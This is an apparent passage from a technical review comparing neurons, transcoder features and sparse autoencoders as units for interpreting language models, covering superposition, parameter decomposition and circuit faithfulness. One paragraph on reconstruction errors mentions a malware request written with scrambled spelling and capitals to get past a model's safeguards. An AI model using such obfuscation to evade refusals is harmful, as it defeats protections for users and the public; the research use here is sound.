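Gurnee and colleagues use a stricter test for whether a vector belongs to the J-space, their name for the part of the residual stream that the J-lens describes. The vector must be a sum of only a few token directions, each with a positive weight, though they acknowledge that the number allowed is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers could apply this test to neurons by approximating each output vector with, say, ten token directions and recording how much of its squared length they cover. If they cover 60% for a neuron and 10% for a typical random vector,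 the neuron's output is clearly related to words. If they cover 10% for both, the neuron's top tokens mean little.

Many neurons probably fail this test. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the features a model represents lie outside the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, though it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Much of the model's processing of grammar, for example, must therefore use vectors that the lens can't express well.

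A neuron might help an attention head find the subject of a sentence by adding the information "this noun is the subject", for which there may be no token. Its J-lens reading could then look like nonsense, even if the neuron is essential for choosing "are" over "is" and has a clear role in a circuit. Methods that trace which later neurons use its output have a better chance of explaining it.

How informative the J-lens is about a neuron also depends on the neuron's layer. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, J-lens readings were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they became predictions of the next token. If Llama follows the same pattern, the lens would be most informative about neurons in the middle layers. It would be of little use in about the first ten of Llama's 32 layers and would show little beyond immediate word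 choices in the last few.

Even there, the lens may give more weight to effects that appear soon. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens as an average over anticipated future outputs and find that it mainly reflects a few concepts over a short horizon. A neuron that helps a model plan the end of a paragraph might therefore have a weak reading.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a much less optimistic count for GPT-2, using a different method. It names 27 neurons with clear individual roles and classifies about 3,040 others as entangled, so fewer than 1% are individually readable. The total is about the number of neurons in one layer of the smallest GPT-2. The 27 seem to direct the computation, while knowledge is spread over the rest. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 without gated MLPs, so this proportion may not apply to Llama.

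### The same vector at another layer

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this by moving outputs from one layer to another. For example, a vector that promotes words about Texas when a neuron in layer 15 adds it should still promote them when the researchers add it at layer 20.

The approximately shared code across layers answers a common objection to neurons, because it lets researchers compare output vectors from different layers directly, without first translating between layers. Neurons in different layers that keep strengthening the same concept should have similar output vectors, so a circuit could show them as one group, much as a cross-layer transcoder represents them with one feature.

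The finding is compatible with the reason for having a J-lens, though the two seem to conflict. Gurnee and colleagues developed the J-lens partly because the logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and gives unreadable results in earlier layers. But layers can share coordinates with each other that differ from those the unembedding matrix uses, as in the earlier "Texas" example. If layer 28 copies 0.8 of the first coordinate into the second, the vector (1, 0) arrives at the output as (1, 0.8) whether a neuron adds it at layer 10 or layer 20. If the vector is added after layer 28, it stays (1, 0) and no longer affects "Texas".

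The contents of the residual stream can also change while the code stays the same. Early layers might mostly add information about spelling and later ones about meaning, just as two chapters of a book can cover different subjects in the same language. Comparing the whole stream at two layers would show a large change whether the contents or the code had changed.

Some of the stability comes from the architecture itself. A layer adds its output to its input, h + f(h), so its Jacobian is I + A, where I leaves the vector unchanged and A describes the effect of the layer's own computation. For two layers in a row, the result is

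`(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁`

The first term, I, is the direct path to the end of the model, and it is the same wherever a neuron adds its vector. Any vector that acts mainly through this path will therefore seem to keep its meaning when moved. This includes many vectors that no later neuron uses.

A more demanding comparison would subtract the direct path and check whether moved vectors still have the same effect on later neurons and attention heads, using random vectors of the same length as a baseline. If neurons' outputs kept their indirect effects much better than random vectors did, the shared code would be something the model had learned. In related work, Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors interact with the model's weights, in both earlier and later layers, more broadly than other vectors do. This suggests that many circuits share a common format, at least for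 concepts that the model can put into words.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They describe factual recall as following several interpretable paths.

A single neuron could in principle store a fact. To recognise Neil Armstrong as an astronaut, a model has to combine his two names, since Louis Armstrong was a musician and so is Neil Young. A simple ReLU neuron can do this by computing

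`ReLU(Neil + Armstrong − 1)`

where each term is 1 if the name is present and 0 otherwise. The neuron has an activation of 1 for the full name and 0 for either name alone, and it could add "astronaut" to the residual stream. Researchers could then remove this fact by switching off one neuron.

Real models seem to spread most facts across many neurons. Suppose the right answer leads the most likely wrong one by 6 logits, and 40 neurons each contribute 0.15 of that lead. Switching off one neuron leaves a lead of 5.85, and switching off ten leaves 4.5, which still makes the right answer about 90 times as likely as the wrong one. The lead disappears only when all 40 are off. Redundant paths, like those Yavuz found in chains of reasoning, would make each neuron look even less important when tested alone.

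A neuron can be necessary for retrieving a fact without containing anything specific to it, like Yavuz's neurons for capitals. It is therefore risky to say that a neuron stores a fact. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to identify what they called "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an earlier language model. *Darkness Visible* tested the knowledge-neuron claim on GPT-2 and found neurons that route information rather than store facts.

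Shone and Dunlap's result improves on a bare list of important neurons because the neurons' meanings are related to the answer. But this is a weak requirement, since many neurons active on a question about where the Colosseum is will probably concern Italy, buildings or ancient history, whether or not they help the model say "Rome". The right comparison is with neurons that are just as active on the same question but have little effect on the answer. If 90% of the important neurons are related to the fact and 85% of the others are too, we learn little from their meanings about how the model recalls it.

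Neurons for related concepts may also fail to distinguish one fact from another. Neurons for "Italy", "ancient" and "capital" would help with the Colosseum, the Pantheon and the Roman Forum. Switching them off could damage all three facts, and their labels wouldn't show which buildings the model knows about. The specific association might depend on how strongly each neuron responds to "Colosseum", or on which neurons fire together, and a list of output words includes neither.

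Whether it is a problem that facts are spread across many neurons depends on the researcher's goal. Deleting one fact while leaving related facts intact requires a unit that corresponds to that fact, and neurons generally don't provide one. But 40 readable contributions are a long but acceptable explanation of why the model answered "Rome", provided that together they account for its preference for Rome over other cities.

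Learned features may share this difficulty. If a model recalls a fact through several paths, an accurate transcoder should reproduce those paths too, perhaps with fewer units in each. *Darkness Visible* suggests, but does not show, that learned features could separate the knowledge in GPT-2's entangled neurons. A direct test would compare, for the same facts in the same model, how many neurons and how many learned features researchers have to switch off before the answer changes. It would also compare how many neighbouring facts change in each case.

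## Whether MLP neurons hold concepts in superposition

The main theoretical reason for replacing neurons with learned features is superposition. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several concepts, and better descriptions of single neurons can't change that. Some researchers who doubt that neurons work this way still expect superposition in the residual stream. They think a model can store concepts in overlapping directions there, but that computing with overlapping neurons would be much harder.

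### How much fits in 4,096 dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses small networks to study how a model could store more features than it has dimensions. Its argument combines a fact about geometry with an assumption about text.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. Someone could draw about 110,000 random directions before expecting even one pair to overlap by more than 0.1. If the limit is 0.2, the number exceeds a billion billion.

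The assumption is that only a few features are active at once. If `f_i` is the strength of feature *i* and `d_i` its direction, a later layer can read the first feature by taking a dot product:

`x · d_1 = f_1 + f_2 (d_2 · d_1) + f_3 (d_3 · d_1) + …`

Everything after `f_1` is interference. Inactive features contribute nothing, and the overlaps of the active ones have random signs, so they partly cancel. If k other features are active with a strength of 1, the interference is typically √k × 1/64:

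| Active features | Typical error in a reading that should be 0 or 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 |

An error of 0.16 can still cause false detections, because the model has to read the inactive features too. If it stores 100,000 features, 100 are active, and any reading above 0.5 counts as a detection, about 70 inactive features would be detected by chance. Training could find better directions than random ones, for example by keeping features that often occur together further apart.

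### Storing concepts and computing with them

In the residual stream, two overlapping features have different directions, so a later layer can mostly separate them. A neuron, however, reduces its input to a single number and applies a nonlinearity. Suppose a model must compute both ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) but has only one neuron, which computes ReLU(a + b). If a is 1 and b is −1, the neuron outputs 0, although ReLU(a) should be 1. If the output is 1, a later layer cannot determine from this neuron whether a or b caused it.

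A model could get around this through computation in superposition, using a small set of neurons for each function and averaging over the set. Suppose a layer with Llama's 14,336 neurons computes 100,000 functions, each with its own random set of 20 neurons. The average neuron then takes part in about 140 functions, but two sets share only 0.03 neurons on average. If 100 functions are active, other functions disturb about three of the 20 neurons in any one set. The remaining 17 still give the right value, so the average is roughly correct.

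The remaining error enters the next layer. If each of 32 layers added an independent error of 0.16 to a reading, the total would be about √32 × 0.16 = 0.9, nearly as large as the signal. A deep model that computed this way would need error correction, which pushes small false readings back to zero and leaves real ones unchanged. This correction requires a nonlinearity, so it uses up neurons.

### Linsefors's argument

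In November 2026, Linsefors gave four reasons to expect this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models at or close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

Two of the reasons concern noise. Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. In the example above, if cleaning up one function took one neuron, the layer would need 100,000 neurons, but it has 14,336. The correction would therefore also have to run in superposition, which would add more noise.

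A third reason is that the residual stream has to compress information much more than the neurons do. In Llama, 458,752 neurons add their outputs to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron represented exactly one concept, their output vectors would have to overlap. Heavy superposition in the stream is therefore not evidence against neurons that each have a single meaning.

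The fourth reason is an actual count of a small model's parts.

### Counting the parts of a small model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weights instead of its activations. Linsefors is one of the paper's eight authors, half of whom work at Goodfire. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

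`W ≈ U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + U_3 V_3ᵀ + …`

Each piece responds to one input direction, V, and adds a multiple of one output direction, U. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find more mechanisms than there are neurons.

A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs on each token. Training reduces the number of subcomponents needed while preserving the model's output when the others are weakened or removed in any combination. Testing every combination is infeasible, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that damage the output most.

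VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and 3,072 neurons per layer. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 stayed "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of them per token.

| Layer | MLP neurons | Live subcomponents, including attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 | 3,709 |
| 1 | 3,072 | 848 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 1,943 |
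| 3 | 3,072 | 3,472 |
| Total | 12,288 | 9,972 |

The total number of live subcomponents is below the number of neurons, even though it includes attention and counts the MLP's input and output matrices separately. In layer 1, 386 of the live subcomponents belong to attention and 462 to the MLP, which has 3,072 neurons.

The count also doesn't seem to depend on how many subcomponents the method starts with. In a separate test with a slightly different definition of "alive", between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive whether the method started with half as many or four times as many. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given.

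One reason to be careful with this evidence is that the decomposition loses some of the model's ability. When Bushnaq and colleagues masked the subcomponents that the method classified as unnecessary, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02, depending on the masking rule. The original model reached those losses after 8% to 27% of its training. The missing performance may come from many rare computations, which would raise the count.

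VPD can also merge computations that use the same neurons. The researchers describe a theoretical network that runs 64 circuits, in groups of eight, through layers only 21 neurons wide. Without an extra penalty, nothing in VPD would favor separating the eight circuits in a group. The researchers added such a penalty, but they had seen signs in some decompositions that one subcomponent was performing two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was positive or negative.

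If 462 subcomponents cover everything the layer 1 MLP does, that MLP is probably far below capacity, and Linsefors cautions against expecting superposition in such a case. A better test would use a model that needs nearly all its neurons. Even a correct count below the number of neurons wouldn't show that each subcomponent corresponds to one neuron, since a few mechanisms can still be spread over many neurons.

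### More facts than neurons

Linsefors also addresses the objection that language models must use superposition because they seem to store more facts than they have neurons. One answer that fits her position is that a fact doesn't need its own neuron. Twenty neurons that each detect one property can be on or off in over a million combinations, and later weights can respond to a combination while each neuron keeps a single meaning.

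MLP weights have room to store many facts per neuron. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building an MLP that stores facts without training. The number of parameters it needs for F facts grows in proportion to F log F, which is the best possible rate. A neuron in Llama has 12,288 parameters across its gate, up and output vectors. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the logarithm binary, a million facts would take about 20 million parameters, or 1,600 neurons, which is more than 600 facts per neuron.

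This construction shows that we can infer little about the number of concepts from the number of facts, but it doesn't show that the neurons involved are readable. A Hebbian memory stores each association as a small change to shared weights, so one could reasonably call the facts themselves superposed. Linsefors doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice, and here the label does little to help us interpret the neurons. Anyone reading a circuit needs to know whether each neuron's contribution makes sense, and Shone and Dunlap found that it usually does when a model recalls a fact.

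Their finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once bears more directly on the dispute and is evidence for Linsefors's view, at least for concepts that the lens can translate into words. If neurons computed in superposition, each neuron's output vector would have to contribute to many unrelated functions, and a lens should often show a mixture of unrelated concepts.

### Rereading the vision evidence

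The idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together came largely from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata, who helped produce that evidence, now rejects this interpretation. He retrained the original architecture and tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find. They first responded to one thing and then expanded to sensibly related things, as the "iy" neuron did in a language model.

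The strongest evidence for superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019 and published the next year in *Zoom In*. In this circuit, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

If that interpretation is right, a later neuron should detect cars from the combined activity of the dog neurons. Suppose a car adds 0.3 to each of ten dog neurons. A later neuron could detect the car by adding up all ten, because a real dog would strongly activate only one or two of them. Without such a neuron, the network would store "car" but never use it. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination, and attributes the circuit to ordinary generalization and composition. It was the only example in the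 paper and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easily interpretable, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He concludes that a fixable learning problem made the original last layer messy, and that weak interpretability tools made it look worse.

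If networks use superposition, smaller ones should pack their concepts more tightly. Cammarata trained versions of the vision network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is the most informative part of the vision evidence because it varies network size, the supposed cause of superposition.

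It still relies on one researcher's judgement of what is readable, in a network that only has to sort images into about a thousand categories. A language model has to represent far more concepts, so its concepts may be more likely to share neurons.

Earlier work on the original network also found structure that isn't visible in single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps among the known ones. It also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer features. The extra curve detectors don't necessarily mean superposition. If one neuron responds best to curves at 30 degrees and another to curves at 60, a direction halfway between them may well respond best to 45, even if the network doesn't use that angle separately. The split neurons are harder to explain without superposition.

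### The case for superposition in neurons

Small networks can compute in superposition, but some only appear to. One toy model has 50 neurons and appears to compute 100 ReLU functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the model lowers its loss by mixing its inputs through a noisy residual stream, without computing all 100 functions.

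*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that, in later work, such a network did learn to compute in superposition when trained to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Each feature had its own sparse set of neurons, much like the sets of 20 described earlier.

The way the two objectives weight large errors suggests why. With squares, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 combined, and with fourth powers it adds a hundred times as much as they do. Superposition replaces a few large errors with many small ones, so the fourth power favours it far more. Language models minimise neither quantity, and the toy models don't show which case language models resemble.

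There is some evidence from real models. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, explain, the theory predicts that a model should correct noise while preserving real features, so it should react more to a push along a feature than to a push in another direction. They tested this in six models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B:

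1. They found directions for concepts such as gender by comparing prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home".
2. They rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards one concept, or towards a mixture of two.
3. They measured how much the second-to-last layer changed, and recorded the angle at which the change passed a threshold.

Small rotations had little effect, as error correction would predict. Mixtures also needed a larger rotation than single concepts. The researchers summarise this with an exponent p, which is 2 if the model treats the mixture like any other direction and higher if it favours the single concepts. They measured p at about 2.3 for concepts and about 2 for random directions.

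The pattern held in every model, but it is modest. When p is 2.3 and the model is equally sensitive to two concepts, an even mixture of them has to be only about 5% larger than a single concept to have the same effect. The result is evidence against Linsefors's guess that error correction isn't worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about neurons, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intervened on the residual stream. A neuron that represents only gender could also ignore weak inputs and respond to strong ones, so Linsefors's main claim could still be true even if the models do correct errors.

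Three months before Shone and Dunlap's post, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still described the neuron basis as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also point out a problem that would remain even if each neuron held a single concept. Units in different layers affect each other through the narrow residual stream, so two unrelated units can have a sizeable connection just because their directions overlap. Two neighbouring layers of Llama contain about 206 million pairs of neurons, so many accidental connections are possible. Tracing a circuit on real text avoids the accidental connections between neurons that are never active together, but someone who reads only the weights can't tell these from connections the model uses.

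The published reply to Cammarata by inneratom-ai concerns activation sparsity, and its results are consistent with either view. A model may need many neurons on each token because each concept is spread across many neurons, or because many neurons each have a small function. A follow-up by the same author, which is due to test descriptions of individual neurons, should be more relevant.

### Why small circuits don't settle the question

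The 200-node circuit for subject-verb agreement counts against one version of superposition, in which every concept is spread thinly over thousands of neurons. But a small circuit is compatible with neurons that each serve many functions. In the layer that computes 100,000 functions with sets of 20 neurons, keeping the right 20 neurons would preserve any one function almost perfectly, even though each of those neurons also helps compute about 139 others.

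Faithfulness tests wouldn't reveal the other concepts a neuron responds to. Suppose three neurons together represent "plural", and one of them also responds to French, another to computer code and the third to dates. The benchmark's short English sentences contain no French, code or dates, so all three neurons vary only with grammatical number there. They would look like clean plural detectors, and the circuit would be small, faithful and complete.

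Comparing circuits for different tasks gives limited evidence about whether neurons hold concepts in superposition. Li and Subramani found that most pairs of tasks shared few neurons. But random sets of 20 neurons out of 14,336 would also share almost none, even if each neuron had 140 uses, so a comparison of six tasks could easily miss nearly all of a neuron's other uses.

A polysemantic neuron can still be readable within a given circuit. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates the meanings of polysemantic neurons in vision models by identifying the circuits that run through them. If the "plural" neuron above receives its input from different earlier neurons when the text is French, an analyst can tell the two uses apart without replacing the neuron with learned features. The analyst would still need a separate description for each use, and 140 descriptions would be far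 too many.

Evidence against superposition in neurons therefore has to come from following single neurons across all kinds of text. If each neuron in a layer had 140 equally strong roles, a random sample of its strongest activations would look mostly unrelated. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main role, if it holds up, is hard to reconcile with this form of superposition. The estimate is compatible with a weaker form, in which each neuron has one strong role and many faint ones, and the model adds up the faint responses of many neurons. Audits of strong activations would miss these faint roles. To test for them, researchers could remove only the weak activations of a few hundred neurons and check whether the model loses particular concepts or just gets slightly worse at everything.

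## What learned features and sparsely trained models offer instead

The two main alternatives to reading an ordinary model's neurons are to train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as learned features, or to train a new model with so few connections that people can follow them one by one. Both have produced circuits that a person can read from end to end. But learned features leave part of the computation unexplained, and sparsely trained models are far less capable than ordinary ones.

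### Replacing the MLPs with features

Tracing influence between neurons involves arbitrary choices, such as how to divide the credit between a gated neuron's two factors. Transcoder features avoid this problem because each one simply adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. If researchers hold attention and normalisation fixed, they can calculate exactly what each earlier feature adds to that sum. For example, if three features with activations of 2, 1 and 3 connect to a later one with weights of 0.5, 1 and −0.2, they contribute 1, 1 and −0.6, for a total of 1.4.

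These sums are exact for the transcoder, but the transcoder only approximates the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the approximation by building a "replacement model", in which a CLT's predictions replace the outputs of the original model's MLPs. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

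To study a particular prompt, researchers build a corrected version of the model in which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the MLPs. At every layer and token, this version adds back the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction, and it keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. Its outputs therefore match the original model's exactly, however poor the CLT's predictions are. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs and no description. The important measure is therefore how much of the influence on the output comes from features rather than from error nodes.

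The largest CLTs had these properties:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The best argument for this approach is that few features are active at once. By comparison, even the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. But the feature count comes from a much less accurate approximation of the original model. A replacement model that changes half of the top predictions, even on hard prompts, would almost certainly exceed the 2.9% limit.

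A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also shortens paths across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced that path with features in the first layer. In their example graphs for this kind of analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

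Shorter paths leave fewer places for errors to enter. With a CLT, the important nodes in graphs for another prompt get 80% of their input from features or words, compared with 78% with separate transcoders. The gap is much wider for the share of influence that can be traced back to the words without passing through an error node, which is 61% for the CLT and 37% for the separate transcoders. Raising the input shares to the power of the path lengths above gives roughly similar figures, about 0.60 for the CLT (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 for the separate transcoders (0.78^3.7).

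The shortcut can also hide what the model does. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature strengthened each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the graph misrepresents its mechanism.

### A neuron baseline chosen by activation

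Ameisen and colleagues also compared features with neurons. They set neuron activations below a threshold to zero and measured, at a range of thresholds, how well the remaining neurons reproduced the model and how well a language model could describe them. CLTs beat separate transcoders on every measure, and both substantially outperformed the neurons. To compare graphs, they used a threshold at which the neurons' descriptions scored about as well as descriptions of the features in their smallest sets.

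This is the most direct evidence that features are better than neurons for building readable graphs, but it has an important gap because a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its effect on a particular output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5. Their estimated effects are 0.1 and 0.5. The second neuron's is five times as large, but an activation threshold of 5 would keep only the first. In a model with gated neurons, a positive threshold also removes all negative activations, however strong.

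The small neuron circuits of 2026 come from ranking neurons by attribution, a method this baseline did not use. But Arora and colleagues mainly measured the size of circuits, not how easy the neurons in them are to describe. Their result therefore weakens the case that features give smaller circuits, but does little to refute the finding that features are easier to describe than neurons.

### What the features miss

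Reconstruction error is spread unevenly over text, so an error of 10% or 20% matters more than it would if it were even. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features related to refusal. They suggest the CLT did badly because the prompt was so unlike its training data.

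Pruning discards more. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the inputs to important nodes, a graph of 55 nodes (the default setting) accounted for 70%, and a graph of 27 nodes accounted for 58%.

A CLT with a small reconstruction error may still compute its outputs differently from the model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the same features in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs still have predictive value, since the influence they assign to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model.

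Feature circuits, like neuron circuits, don't fully explain attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph contains a feature that marks the text after "(B)" as the correct answer, but it doesn't show how the model worked out that this answer was correct.

### Features that are too specific

A larger set of features can divide one useful concept into many narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. The features also became less general as the CLT grew. Adding features reduces reconstruction error but can make a particular concept harder to find.

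In feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some cases that more specific features cover. For example, if separate features cover New York and Los Angeles, the general feature for US cities may stop responding to those two. An analyst who relied on the general feature's label would then wrongly conclude, for either city, that the model wasn't processing a US city.

Ameisen and colleagues deal with feature splitting by grouping related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and may lose information. Arora and colleagues had to group neurons too, so using features instead of neurons doesn't avoid this step. Ameisen and colleagues consider newer designs promising, such as Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to learn broad and narrow features together.

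### The cost of a second network

Ameisen and colleagues estimate what it would cost to train a CLT for two open models on H100 GPUs, a common type of AI chip:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The smaller run would take about nine days on one GPU, and the larger one about 20 days on eight. A laboratory could easily afford either, but the compute required grows much faster than the model. Most of it goes to the CLT's output vectors, because each feature has a separate one for every later layer. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the estimate for Gemma 2 2B implies a CLT with around 63 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as Gemma itself.

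Researchers need to train a CLT only once and can then trace as many prompts as they like. That makes a CLT reasonable for a model that many people will study for a long time.

### Readable features in random networks

A feature with a clear description may reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and a judge used each description to identify the tokens that activated the feature.

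In many cases, particularly with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so the test wasn't so easy that anything would pass.

Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, whereas those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, and an SAE can extract it. This result therefore shows that a good average description score is weak evidence of learned computation, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

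Neuron descriptions need the same control. Tigges and colleagues took their random directions from the trained model. Describing neurons in a version of that model with random weights would test how much of the neurons' apparent meaning comes from training.

SAEs can also do well when many of their weights are random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when part of an SAE's weights stayed frozen at random values, classifiers using five of its features did only 3% to 8% worse than those using a fully trained SAE. A version whose random output directions could change slightly reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE.

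### Tests against simpler methods

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help researchers detect those concepts in text and steer the model with them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses in two Gemma 2 models. Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora, who led the study, later led the work on neuron circuits. The study took 500 concepts for each of four layers from existing labels of SAE features, so every concept should have had a matching feature.

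For steering, a judge model rated whether the reply included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. The detection score is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
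| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means, a very simple baseline, beat SAEs at both tasks. Its vector is the model's average activations on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused most of the SAEs' trouble with detection, because choosing features with labelled examples nearly closed the gap. Choosing them this way didn't help with steering.

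Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial defence of SAEs. They matched features to the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. Steering with these features scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench but below prompting. This shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but because the researchers selected concepts to suit the features, it doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for any concept someone wants.

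Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection on a larger scale, using 113 datasets with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained classifiers, known as probes, on either SAE features or the model's raw activations. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and checked whether having SAE probes among the options improved the final result. SAE probes were chosen for only 14 datasets, and including them as an option made the average result slightly worse.

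A probe trained on a large, balanced dataset may do well without an SAE, so Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes with little data, unequal classes or wrong labels. SAEs did not improve the results on average in any of these conditions. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes.

These results count seriously against SAEs as practical tools, but they bear only indirectly on circuits. In both studies, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. A probe on raw activations receives everything the SAE does, so an SAE can help only by making the information easier to use. The more distinctive purpose of SAEs is to suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, and neither study measured that.

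Direct comparisons of SAE features with neurons have given mixed results. Chaudhary and Geiger found that features were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information (cited in Kantamneni et al.). A 2025 comparison by Fereidouni and others found that features were less polysemantic than neurons (cited in Jørgensen and Hansen).

### Training a model with few connections

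Another approach is to make the model itself easier to read. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, presented small models that OpenAI had trained on Python code with most of their weights held at zero. The method has four main steps:

1. Start training an ordinary transformer. After each update, keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero.
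2. Keep fewer and fewer weights during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero at the end.
3. Choose a simple task with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
4. Learn which nodes the model can do without on this task, and set them to their average activation over the training data.

The fourth step gives every node a switch and adjusts the switches to make the circuit as small as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. A loss of 0.15 means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. Nodes include neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block takes input from the residual stream or adds to it. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

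Across 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Part of the difference comes from counting edges rather than neurons. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. The factor of 16 therefore doesn't mean the sparse model needs 16 times fewer neurons.

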